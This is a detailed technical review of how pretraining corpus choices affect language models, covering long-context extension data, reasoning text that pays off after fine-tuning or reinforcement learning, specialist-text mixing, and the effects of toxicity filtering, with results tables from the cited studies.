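A language model wrote the exercises, which ask, for example, how often certain words occur in a long section. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) explains why such exercises may be useful. A model can usually predict the next token from the text just before it, even in a long document, so natural text gives it little practice in connecting distant passages. The Qwen team therefore added tasks to the training data, such as putting shuffled paragraphs back in order.

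The short text protects abilities that the model already has. In an early Olmo 3 trial, a mixture with 66 per cent long text lowered scores on a set of standard benchmarks by 2.5 points, while one with 34 per cent lowered them by 0.8. Some loss remained in the final models, where the average mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4 at 7 billion parameters and from 69.7 to 61.4 at 32 billion. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) also found that the long-context versions of Olmo 3 and Phi-3 did worse than their short-context counterparts when prompts contained few or no examples. Standard benchmarks can therefore show the harm done by extending a model's context without showing the benefit.

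### Why perplexity and simple retrieval tests misled developers

In 2024, developers often judged long-context models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, or by a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model must find one sentence hidden in a long document. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (Gao, Wettig et al., 2024) replaced these with a broad set of tasks, including answering questions from retrieved passages, ranking passages by relevance and learning from many examples in the prompt.

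They continued training a Llama 3 model on mixtures of long and short text, and compared web pages, scientific papers, books and code repositories as sources of the long text. Repositories were especially good for recall and books for several other tasks, and an equal mixture of the two gave the best average score. They chose 60 per cent long and 40 per cent short text. *Instella* (2025) later used their data, in about the same ratio, to extend the context window of a 3-billion-parameter model from 4K to 128K tokens.

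Selecting by perplexity would have led to a different choice, because perplexity continued to improve as the share of long text rose, even though a model trained only on long text did worse on the tasks. Perplexity averages over every token, and few tokens depend on distant text. If a model's loss falls by 1 on one token in a hundred, the average falls by only 0.01. Needle tests could not distinguish between many of the models because their scores were already nearly perfect.

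Gao and colleagues also tested their models after SFT. Some improvements in ranking passages and using retrieved ones appeared only at that stage, so testing the base model alone would have shown no gain on those tasks from further long-context training.

### What long documents add during extension

The clearest evidence on data for context extension comes from Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*. They extended the context windows of three existing models. For each model, every arm trained on the same number of tokens, and only the documents varied. One arm packed short documents into long sequences. The other two replaced 34 per cent of the tokens with long documents, chosen at random in one arm and by a measure of how much the text depends on distant context in the other.

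That measure, LongPPL, compares a scoring model's predictions with long and short contexts. A token $x_i$ counts as a key token if

$$\log P(x_i \mid \text{long context}) - \log P(x_i \mid \text{short context}) > \alpha$$

and the model predicts the token well enough with the long context. The selected documents were those in which more than 5 per cent of the scored tokens were key tokens. The tests included RULER, a set of artificial retrieval, tracking and counting tasks.

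| Model and test | Short documents only | With random long documents | With selected long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, RULER average up to 128K | 77.2 | 78.6 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, RULER at 256K | 67.4 | 73.1 | 77.2 |
| OLMo 3-7B, RULER at 256K | 43.7 | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT, LongBench v2 | 33.2 | 33.9 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT, MRCR | 24.6 | 25.0 | 25.6 |

Long documents helped most at the full length of the new window. Qwen3-8B's average on seven short benchmarks was almost identical in all three arms, so those tests would not have detected the difference. The gains after SFT are smaller, but they were measured on different tests, so they do not show that SFT reduced the benefit. On LongBench v2, the selected documents' 1.1-point advantage over the random ones is about six of 503 questions, which could be chance.

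Most of the improvement was in retrieval. In a separate comparison without short documents, selected long documents raised the recall score at 128K from 62.8 to about 83.5, but changed the score for answering questions about long documents by at most 1.1 points at any length. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern as Qwen2.5-7B's context window was extended from 4K to 32K. Retrieval improved throughout, while reasoning accuracy stayed at around 10 per cent.

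Other developers have found little or no benefit from adding more long text. Hugging Face extended *SmolLM3*'s context window from 4K to 64K tokens with 100 billion tokens of training. In ablations, extra code repositories, books and long web pages did not improve its scores on RULER or HELMET, a broader set of long-context tasks. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that adding the Olmo 3 extension data to the team's own mixture lowered RULER scores by 2 to 3 points at every length.

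These results do not conflict with the gains over short documents alone, because both teams' mixtures already contained naturally long examples. They suggest that the benefit of adding more long documents depends on what the mixture already includes and how developers choose the additions. Even the same measure can give different results. Ettinger and colleagues used LongPPL to discard documents with extreme or low scores and found no advantage over a simple filter based on how well a document compresses. Jia and colleagues also found little difference when they used LongPPL to keep the middle 60 per cent. Their gains came from keeping only documents with many key tokens. These documents came from Tencent's internal corpus, so other teams cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

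### Whether the original corpus sets a limit

The experiments with extension data do not show whether the original corpus limits what a model can learn later. All three models had finished their original pretraining, and Qwen3 had already trained on 32K sequences. To test this, developers would have to pretrain models on different corpora and then give them the same extension. None of the studies discussed here did so.

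There are reasons to expect a small effect. With a 4K window, the model trains on the same pieces whether or not the corpus keeps long documents whole, so those documents can matter only through their content and style. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) cites an argument that pretrained models are already disposed to handle longer inputs and need only light further training. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that abundant long text was not the key to strong performance, and that extending a pretrained model to longer sequences was about as effective as training on long sequences from the start. However, its models were built by further training Llama 2, so the finding about long text probably concerns the data used for that further training.

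Other decisions made before extension can have a lasting effect. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) pretrained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, then gave each the same 10-billion-token extension to 64K. The models differed in their pretraining window and in details of their architecture, such as how they normalize internal values. After extension, their scores on HELMET at 32K ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

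Tests before extension predicted later scores poorly. The average of 16 standard benchmarks explained only 17 per cent of the variation in those scores, and even an 8K version of HELMET explained only 32 per cent. The worst architecture still scored lower after 50 billion tokens of extension data than the Llama 3 architecture did after 1 billion.

All 26 models trained on the same data, so these differences are not evidence about the corpus. The closest evidence is the comparison of pretraining windows. After extension, models pretrained with a 4K window scored 1 to 2 points lower on average than those pretrained with an 8K window, which suggests that seeing longer stretches of text early helps a little. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* reports a similar pattern at a later stage, where models that had trained on more text at 32K generally did better after the same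 extension to 128K.

### The supply of long documents

The context-extension stage needs long documents even if short-window pretraining does not, and developers often take them from their pretraining sources. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) selected long documents from sources similar to those used earlier in pretraining, but could not find enough naturally long documents with images at three of the four extension lengths. A corpus that performs best in ablations at a 4K context length may therefore contain too few long documents for a later extension.

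Web pages provide relatively little long text. In *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a filtered corpus of European Portuguese, more than 90 per cent of the documents have fewer than 4,000 tokens. Books are much longer, but Freeburg reports that they fell from about 15 per cent of the Pile in 2020 to 0.2 per cent of Dolma in 2024. Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3, has no book source. This decline reflects the developers' choice of sources. None of these studies measured whether quality filters or deduplication remove long documents more often than short ones.

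To find out how much long text a filter removes, developers would need to count the tokens in each range of document lengths before and after filtering. Counting documents would be a poor substitute. Olmo 3's pool of long PDFs contains 22.3 million documents, and the 12,200 longest average about 2.2 million tokens each. Losing 1,000 of these would remove about 2.2 billion tokens but less than 0.005 per cent of the documents.

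### Adding an extension to the ablation

A short trial of long-context extension can reveal differences that ordinary benchmarks miss. Bertsch and colleagues extended models of two architectures at several points in pretraining. The better architecture was already ahead after 70 billion tokens, and the gap stayed fairly consistent from 140 billion to 2 trillion. Extending for 10 billion tokens after 140 billion adds about 7 per cent to the number of training tokens, though each token takes more compute to process in a long sequence. Bertsch and colleagues leave open how small the model or the extension could be while still revealing the difference. Jia and colleagues found clear differences between sets of extension data using a 3-billion-parameter model and 6 billion tokens.

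Developers could separate the effect of the original corpus from that of the extension data by pretraining one model on a corpus that includes books and code repositories and another on the same corpus without them. They would then extend one copy of each model with long documents and another with only short documents. If the two models extended with long documents performed equally well, the extension would have repaired any damage from the original corpus. If a gap remained, the choice of original corpus would have had a lasting effect, at least for an extension of that length. Developers should run the final tests after SFT and include tasks beyond retrieval.

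## Pretraining data whose benefit shows only after fine-tuning

An ordinary ablation evaluates just the base model, so it misses any benefit that first appears after SFT or reinforcement learning. Since 2025, several experiments have tested for such benefits, mostly in mathematics and other reasoning tasks.

### Reasoning text in pretraining

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, followed four versions of a corpus from pretraining into post-training. They pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One model saw only a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with worked answers made up 20 per cent of the text:

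- The diverse arm used a set of 336 billion tokens on mathematics, code, science and general reasoning. The answers vary in quality and average about 550 tokens.
- The high-quality arm used 1.2 million examples, mostly mathematics, in which strong models reason at length. These answers average more than 10,000 tokens.
- The combined arm used both sets.

They then gave all four models SFT on the high-quality set, and continued with reinforcement learning on the weakest and the strongest.

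| Pretraining corpus | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| With high-quality reasoning | 55.0 | 37.3 | not run |
| With diverse reasoning | 64.1 | 46.7 | not run |
| With both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

Each column averages a different set of tests, and the later sets are harder, so only scores in the same column are comparable. The paper's headline 19 per cent average gain from early reasoning data is the 18.7-percentage-point difference between a single pair of models in the last column. The paper also reports a 39.32 per cent improvement on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but the published average scores rise by 25.4 points, from 14.2 to 39.6.

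Most of the benefit was visible before post-training. As a base model, the diverse arm led the general one by 11.4 points overall and by 28.4 in mathematics, so an ordinary ablation at this size would have shown its advantage. The same ablation would not have separated the diverse arm from the combined one, because the two tied as base models. After SFT they differed by 4.25 points, although the high-quality examples probably made up only about 1 per cent of the combined corpus. Despite the tie, the combined base model was 3.2 points worse at mathematics and 2.7 points better at code. After SFT, it was better at both.

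Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect that SFT unlocks. A simpler explanation may be that the combined model trained on the same examples in both stages, since the SFT set was the high-quality set they had added to the combined corpus. To rule this out, they would have to fine-tune on high-quality examples that none of the models had been trained on. They also trained only one model per arm, so it is unclear how much a 4-point gap could vary by chance.

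Some of the later gap may come from answers that the models failed to complete. The general-only model's MMLU score fell from 61.7 as a base model to 52.1 after SFT and 41.1 after reinforcement learning, while the combined model's score rose from 65.4 to 73.5 and then slipped to 72.9. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions, the general-only model scored 15.9 after SFT and the high-quality arm scored 8.5, while guessing would give 25. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models often produced no usable answer, which is a different fault from poor reasoning.

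### Whether more fine-tuning closes the gap

Akter and colleagues tested whether more SFT could make up for differences in the pretraining corpus by doubling the SFT data for the general-only model. Its score rose from 29.9 to 34.0. (The paper reports a rise of 7.4 points, but from a lower baseline that seems to average several SFT sets.) The gain closed more than half of the gap to the high-quality arm, which the model slightly outscored in science, but only about a fifth of the gap to the combined arm.

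They conclude that SFT cannot replace reasoning text in pretraining. The experiment does not establish this, because they tried only one doubling and the total amounts of reasoning text were unequal. The three reasoning arms received 200 billion tokens of it in pretraining. The SFT stage used 4.8 million examples, or roughly 50 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each, so doubling it supplied only about 100 billion. A test of timing alone would give two models the same reasoning text, one throughout pretraining and the other at the end.

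Averaged over the three reasoning arms, models scored 45.0 after SFT on the high-quality set and 31.5 after SFT on the diverse set. Doubling the diverse set barely raised the average score and lowered the mathematics score by 4.9 points.

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (ICML 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation in which diverse, balanced pretraining data builds abilities that remain hidden until post-training activates them. In this account, SFT works best with a few difficult examples, and too many examples can weaken what the model learned in pretraining. This fits the result for the diverse SFT set. But doubling the high-quality set helped, so the point at which more data becomes harmful must depend on the data. The paper's experiments used GPT-2 models and synthetic data, so they cannot locate that point for a model of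 this size.

### Why reinforcement learning helped Qwen more than Llama

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least occasionally. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used this to explain why two models of similar size responded differently to the same training. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similar, low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30.

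Of the two base models, Qwen more often checked its results, abandoned a failing attempt (backtracking), set intermediate goals, and worked backwards from the target. To see why frequency matters, suppose one model backtracks in 20 per cent of its attempts and another in 0.1 per cent. With four attempts per puzzle, as in this experiment, the first model backtracks at least once on 59 per cent of puzzles and the second on only 0.4 per cent, so training has almost no backtracking to reinforce in the second model.

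Gandhi and colleagues tested the explanation by fine-tuning Llama on Countdown solutions that showed these behaviours. After reinforcement learning, it did about as well as Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, provided they showed the same behaviours. When Llama was instead fine-tuned on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text of the same length, it scored only 30 to 35 per cent.

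That intervention was specific to the game, so they also tried changing the pretraining data:

1. They used a larger Qwen model to find mathematical web pages that showed the four behaviours, and others that showed almost none.
2. The same model rewrote both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, keeping the behaviours present or absent as in the original.
3. They continued Llama's pretraining on one group or the other, with 8.3 million tokens in each case.
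4. They applied the same reinforcement learning to both models.

The model trained on the behaviours matched Qwen, while the control improved little. Since the two training sets had the same size, format and subject, the behaviours are the most likely cause of the difference. But the experiment covers only one game and one small model. The text also came from a Qwen model that rewrote web pages, and the rewritten pages may be easier to learn from than the originals.

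Before any reinforcement learning, the puzzle scores did not reveal this difference, but counting the behaviours in the base models' answers did, so finding it did not require a larger model.

Differences between whole corpora can also widen at this stage. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) midtrained copies of Llama-3.2-3B for 20 billion tokens each on different collections of mathematical web pages, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on two versions of MegaMath-Web-Pro scored slightly higher than the one trained on FineMath-4plus. Reinforcement learning improved the MegaMath models substantially and the FineMath model only marginally. The FineMath model's answers grew to the length limit, often repeating the word "Solution".

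The eventual winner here already had the higher base scores, but its small lead gave no idea of how large the difference would become. When long worked solutions made up 10 per cent of the midtraining text, however, scores after reinforcement learning rose considerably although base scores hardly changed. Short solutions brought no such gain until the team also added 1 per cent instruction-following examples, and then only after about 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also extended midtraining to up to 100 billion tokens and report that the resulting gains often did not appear in standard tests of the base model.

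During reinforcement learning, models that had trained on long solutions sometimes collapsed, and the team had to change the prompt and raise the length limit gradually to stabilise them. Some of the differences between corpora may therefore depend on these settings. With a longer schedule of 220 billion tokens, their Llama models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size on mathematics after reinforcement learning.

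### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. If it only does the latter, the pretraining corpus limits what the finished model can do.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

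$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem with probability $p = 0.05$ per attempt has a pass@128 of 99.9 per cent. If training raises $p$ to 0.6, pass@1 improves twelvefold but pass@128 barely changes. On this view, training has made the model more reliable at a problem it could already solve, whereas a rise in pass@128 would be evidence of a new ability.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) summarises both positions. Yue and colleagues found that the advantage of models trained with reinforcement learning shrinks as $k$ grows, and concluded that the base model limits them. Other papers, including the one that introduced the ProRL method, reported large gains on artificial tasks that the base models could barely do. Yue and colleagues tested ordinary mathematics and code, which are common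 in pretraining text, while the artificial tasks are not.

To test whether this accounts for the disagreement, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. They measured difficulty by the number of operations a problem required and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then used 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

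On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, it consistently raised pass@128 when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the base model could do reliably. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not have this effect. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* similarly predicts that reinforcement learning improves steadily with more data if the tasks are not too difficult for the model.

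These results help reconcile the experiments, but they don't settle what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@128 of only 1.3 per cent, so a large rise may still start from an ability that the model already had but very rarely showed. The harder problems also used operations that the model had already learned, in longer chains.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues presented the same kinds of problem in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. Pretraining covered one setting fully but included only simple, two-operation problems from the other, and they varied how often these appeared. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at all levels of difficulty. When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. When it made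 up 1 per cent, they learned to solve even 20-operation problems in that setting.

A filter that reduced such text from 1 to 0.1 per cent could therefore remove the benefit of later training. The threshold is unlikely to apply to other models. One per cent is a high frequency for a skill in a web corpus, higher than any that Huang and colleagues tested with their invented tasks. A model of 100 million parameters may also need more examples than a large one.

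Midtraining can supply some of what the original corpus lacks. In a third experiment, Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of compute between midtraining and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest problems, combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent. Using most of the compute for midtraining gave the best pass@1 on problems near the edge of the model's ability, while using most of it for reinforcement learning worked better on problems further beyond that edge.

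### Adding specialist text before fine-tuning

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies with a small private collection of specialist text, which they usually save for fine-tuning, should also mix it into pretraining. The paper comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of Dolma, replacing up to 5 per cent of the tokens with repeated passes over a 300-million-token specialist set of chemistry, written music or mathematical proofs. At 5 per cent, the model saw its set about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same specialist set, tuning the learning rate and stopping when the loss on held-out specialist text stopped falling. The models pretrained without specialist data could therefore make as many passes over it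 during fine-tuning as helped them.

Early mixing lowered the final specialist loss by 2.0 per cent for music, 1.5 for proofs and 0.8 for chemistry. These reductions are small, but the ordinary model needed up to 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same loss. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early mixing did better than an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on related multiple-choice tests rose by up to 6 points in mathematics and 4 in music.

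Before fine-tuning, the models had similar losses on general text, so testing them on it would have given no reason to prefer early mixing. During fine-tuning, the ordinary models had to change more to learn the specialist text, and they forgot more of their general knowledge. Baek and colleagues found that including 10 per cent general text in fine-tuning improved the ordinary model, but it remained well behind a model with early mixing and no general text in fine-tuning.

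The lower specialist loss was partly visible earlier, in the base models, to anyone who tested on specialist text. But a short run would have recommended too much of it. For music, a 10 per cent share worked best in runs under 30 billion tokens, and then became harmful as the model overfitted. At 200 billion tokens, the best share was between 2 and 5 per cent. Baek and colleagues describe the specialist test loss after $T$ pretraining tokens as

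$$L_{\text{test}}(T) = A\,T^{-a} + C + B\,T^{g},$$

where $a$ and $g$ are positive and all the constants except $A$ depend on the share of specialist text. The first two terms describe the falling training loss, and the last describes the growing gap between training and test loss. After fitting this curve to runs with shares of up to 5 per cent, they correctly predicted that a 10 per cent share would begin to overfit, at around 70 billion tokens.

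Small collections benefited less. With only 3 or 30 million tokens of music, even a 0.1 per cent share could make the final model worse in long runs. For the 30-million-token set, adding the text in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than including it from the start. Repeating private text dozens of times may also make a model reproduce it, since memorization in the Hubble models was measurable with far fewer copies.

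### Training length as a rival explanation

A model may respond poorly to fine-tuning because pretraining went on too long, regardless of the text used. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same instruction tuning to OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks.

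They attribute this to models' growing sensitivity to changes in their parameters. In controlled experiments, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. At first, the benefit of further pretraining outweighs the extra damage, but eventually the damage grows faster.

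The evidence from the public OLMo checkpoints is weaker than that from the small controlled models, because the learning rate fell during pretraining and so differed between checkpoints. Each controlled model completed its own learning-rate schedule. Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If the number of tokens per parameter determines when the decline starts, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 16 trillion tokens to reach the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to get worse.

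Qwen and Llama have different training histories, so training length could contribute to the original difference between them. It cannot explain the results of the controlled data experiments, because Akter and colleagues pretrained all their models on 1 trillion tokens, Baek and colleagues compared runs of equal length, and Gandhi and colleagues started both of their further-trained models from the same Llama. In an ablation, a tiny proxy trained on thousands of tokens per parameter may become fragile in a way that the target model will not, which would distort a comparison after fine-tuning.

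### Predicting reasoning from small models

Running every candidate corpus through post-training is expensive, and small models solve so few reasoning problems that their scores may be uninformative even then. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) propose a cheaper measure called rBridge. A much stronger model first writes out its reasoning for each benchmark question. The proxy model does not have to solve anything. The researchers measure only how well it predicts the stronger model's reasoning, token by token. For a token $t$, the score is

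$$-\log p_{\text{proxy}}(t) \times w(t),$$

where $w(t)$ is the stronger model's own confidence in that piece of text, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A lower total is better. The two models may divide text into tokens differently, so the method first assigns the stronger model's confidence to individual letters and then averages it over each of the proxy's tokens. The weights should give more influence to steps that matter for the answer than to formatting or incidental wording.

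Koh and colleagues used the measure to rank the 25 DataDecide corpora with proxies of 3.7 to 97.9 million parameters. The ranking correctly predicted which corpus was better for a 1.2-billion-parameter target in 80.8 per cent of pairs, and the measure needed at least 100 times less compute than five existing measures to reach the same accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested it only on ARC Challenge and a set of common-sense questions, leaving out harder mathematics and science tests because a 1.2-billion-parameter target's scores on them are too noisy to rank.

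For larger targets, they compared a 1-billion-parameter proxy with models of 13 and 32 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the rBridge scores explained 87 per cent of the variation in the 13-billion-parameter model's results across six benchmarks, while the proxy's own accuracy explained 30 per cent. After the larger model underwent SFT, rBridge explained 85 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks and the proxy's accuracy explained 33 per cent. Fine-tuning the proxy as well did not help, as its accuracy then explained 30 per cent. Most of the improvement came from using the stronger model's reasoning as the text to predict. Without the confidence weights, the measure still explained 87 per cent before SFT and 82 per cent after it.

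But these comparisons varied only how long the models had trained on a single corpus. Both the proxy and the target improve with more training, so a close relationship between them does not show that the measure can predict which corpus is better. Koh and colleagues tested this at larger scale, but with only two corpora, using a 1-billion-parameter proxy to predict a 7-billion-parameter target. The measure ranked the two correctly on all five benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it predicted 8.2 per cent for the second corpus, and the true score was 8.3. On the common-sense questions, it predicted 54.3 per cent, but the model scored 44.6.

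None of the targets went through reinforcement learning, and none of the tests compared corpora after SFT. It is therefore unknown whether rBridge would have separated Akter and colleagues' diverse and combined arms, or identified the web pages that prepared Llama for reinforcement learning. Since a model scores higher for predicting text that resembles a strong model's reasoning, rBridge might favour corpora with many worked solutions even where these bring no later benefit. Developers could check this with modest compute by applying rBridge to 3-billion-parameter models like those in *OctoThinker* before reinforcement learning, then comparing its ranking with the models' scores afterwards.

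## Toxic text, from recognition to suppression

Developers often remove toxic text (abusive, obscene or threatening) from a corpus so that the model will write less of it. This works, at least on base models, but it also makes the model worse at telling toxic text from harmless text, and it may make toxic output harder to suppress later. A standard ablation would miss these effects because its benchmarks contain no toxic text.

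### What a toxicity filter changes

Longpre and colleagues scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw that rates text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). They pretrained one model on the full corpus and five on versions that excluded documents scoring above a threshold, each with a different cutoff. They trained another model on a version that excluded only the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

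To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on three labelled datasets of offensive or hateful language and tested it on unseen examples. The score, AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one. To measure toxic output, they had the models continue texts without fine-tuning and checked how often Perspective API rated the continuations at 0.5 or more. The table gives percentage changes from the model trained on the full corpus.

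| Documents removed from C4 | Share kept | Recognition | Toxic output | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | 92 | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| None | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98 | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95 | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86 | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76 | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61 | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, but recognition and question answering both got worse. Most of the loss in recognition came from DynaHate, a dataset of deliberately difficult examples. On its final round, AUC fell from 84.2 to 75.6 per cent. On Toxigen, which covers subtle and implicit hostility towards minority groups, AUC fell from 91.1 to 90.2 per cent, so a developer who tested recognition on Toxigen alone would have seen little decline.

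The smaller changes may be noise, because the paper gives two sets of recognition scores for what appears to be the same unfiltered baseline, and they differ by 1.9 points on one of the four test sets. The averages over all four sets differ by only about 0.1 points, so the 5.2 per cent fall is unlikely to come from an unreliable baseline. The strictest filter on the Pile had similar but weaker effects, lowering recognition by 2.7 per cent and toxic output by 31.1 per cent.

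Removing the text rated least toxic gave better recognition than any other toxicity filter, and Longpre and colleagues recommend this kind of filter for models meant to detect abuse. It is not entirely clear why it helped, because removing 8 per cent of the corpus makes the remaining documents only about 8.5 per cent more frequent. A quite different filter also did as well. The model trained with the strictest quality filter averaged 90.3 on the four recognition tests, compared with 90.1 for the model trained without the least toxic text.

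This may be partly because, in both C4 and the Pile, documents with high toxicity scores tended to have higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. Books were the most toxic source in the Pile and also had some of the highest quality scores, since well-edited prose can contain strong language and erotic scenes. Removing books lowered toxic output by 6.2 per cent and recognition of toxic text by 1.3 per cent.

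### The effect of a smaller corpus

Stricter filters also shrink the corpus. With the same number of training steps, a model makes about 1.6 times as many passes over a corpus cut to 61 per cent of its size. Longpre and colleagues say the fall in question-answering performance may come from losing data in general rather than from losing toxic text.

The smaller corpus is a less likely explanation for the fall in recognition, because recognition rose by 1.8 per cent under the strictest quality filter, which kept only 46 per cent of C4. But the better text could have hidden some harm from the smaller corpus, so this comparison does not replace a proper control.

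*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) included such a control in an experiment on BabyLM, a small corpus in which 3.39 per cent of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing these sentences clearly reduced the model's bias and slightly lowered its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance by a similar amount but reduced bias less. So in this experiment, the performance loss came from shrinking the corpus, while the larger drop in bias came from removing toxic text. The experiment did not measure toxicity recognition.

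Longpre and colleagues also argue that developers should prioritize recognition of toxic text when they choose the corpus, since other methods can reduce toxic output after pretraining. This assumes that a model that has seen more toxic text can still learn to avoid writing it. In their experiments, they did not try to suppress toxic output after pretraining.

### How toxic text might help suppression

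Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model trained on some toxic text can end up less toxic than one trained on clean text, because it forms a more distinct internal representation of toxicity.

Inside a language model, a text takes the form of long lists of numbers, called activations. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. A model needs to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

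$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way.

For example, three features in a plane can lie along lines 60 degrees apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third feature becomes more distinct, with an entanglement of 0.17, but the other two become less distinct, with an entanglement of 0.94 each.

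Entanglement matters to anyone who wants to change one concept without disturbing others. If $h$ is an activation and a developer adds an amount $\alpha$ along the direction of feature $i$, the reading for another feature $j$ becomes

$$v_j \cdot (h + \alpha v_i) = v_j \cdot h + \alpha\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

A push of 10 units along the distinct feature changes the readings of the others by at most 1.7 units, while the same push along one of the crowded features changes its neighbour's reading by 9.4 units. If toxicity overlaps with informality or politics, for example, suppressing it will also change how the model handles informal or political text.

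*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out a further difficulty caused by superposition. Researchers estimate a concept's direction from a limited set of contrasting examples, and other factors that vary with the concept in those examples can contaminate the estimate.

### The toy experiment

Li and colleagues first looked for a link between frequency and entanglement in a model small enough to examine completely. Three simple random processes, all using the same four symbols but following different rules, generated the training text. Each process could produce four distinct sequences, and each sequence counted as one feature. The model was a transformer with four layers and only four dimensions, so it had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. In this situation at least one pair of directions must overlap by

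$$\sqrt{\frac{12 - 4}{(12 - 1) \times 4}} \approx 0.43.$$

They then made one of the three processes scarce in the training text, to varying degrees, and trained ten models with different seeds at each setting. When the process supplied little text, its features were more entangled than the other features. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the others' average of about 0.8.

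By analogy, a heavily filtered corpus contains so little toxic text that the model may represent toxicity with directions used mostly for more common concepts. Merullo and colleagues (2025) provide some support from real language models in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They found that models were much more likely to represent a factual relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, as a simple direction if its terms often occurred together in the pretraining text. Their evidence concerns facts, however, and toxicity is a looser concept that depends heavily on context.

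### Adding 4chan posts to a clean corpus

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained OLMo models with 1 billion parameters on a mixture of C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, using different seeds. Each run took at most 12 hours on 16 H100s, which would cost less than $400 at $2 per GPU-hour.

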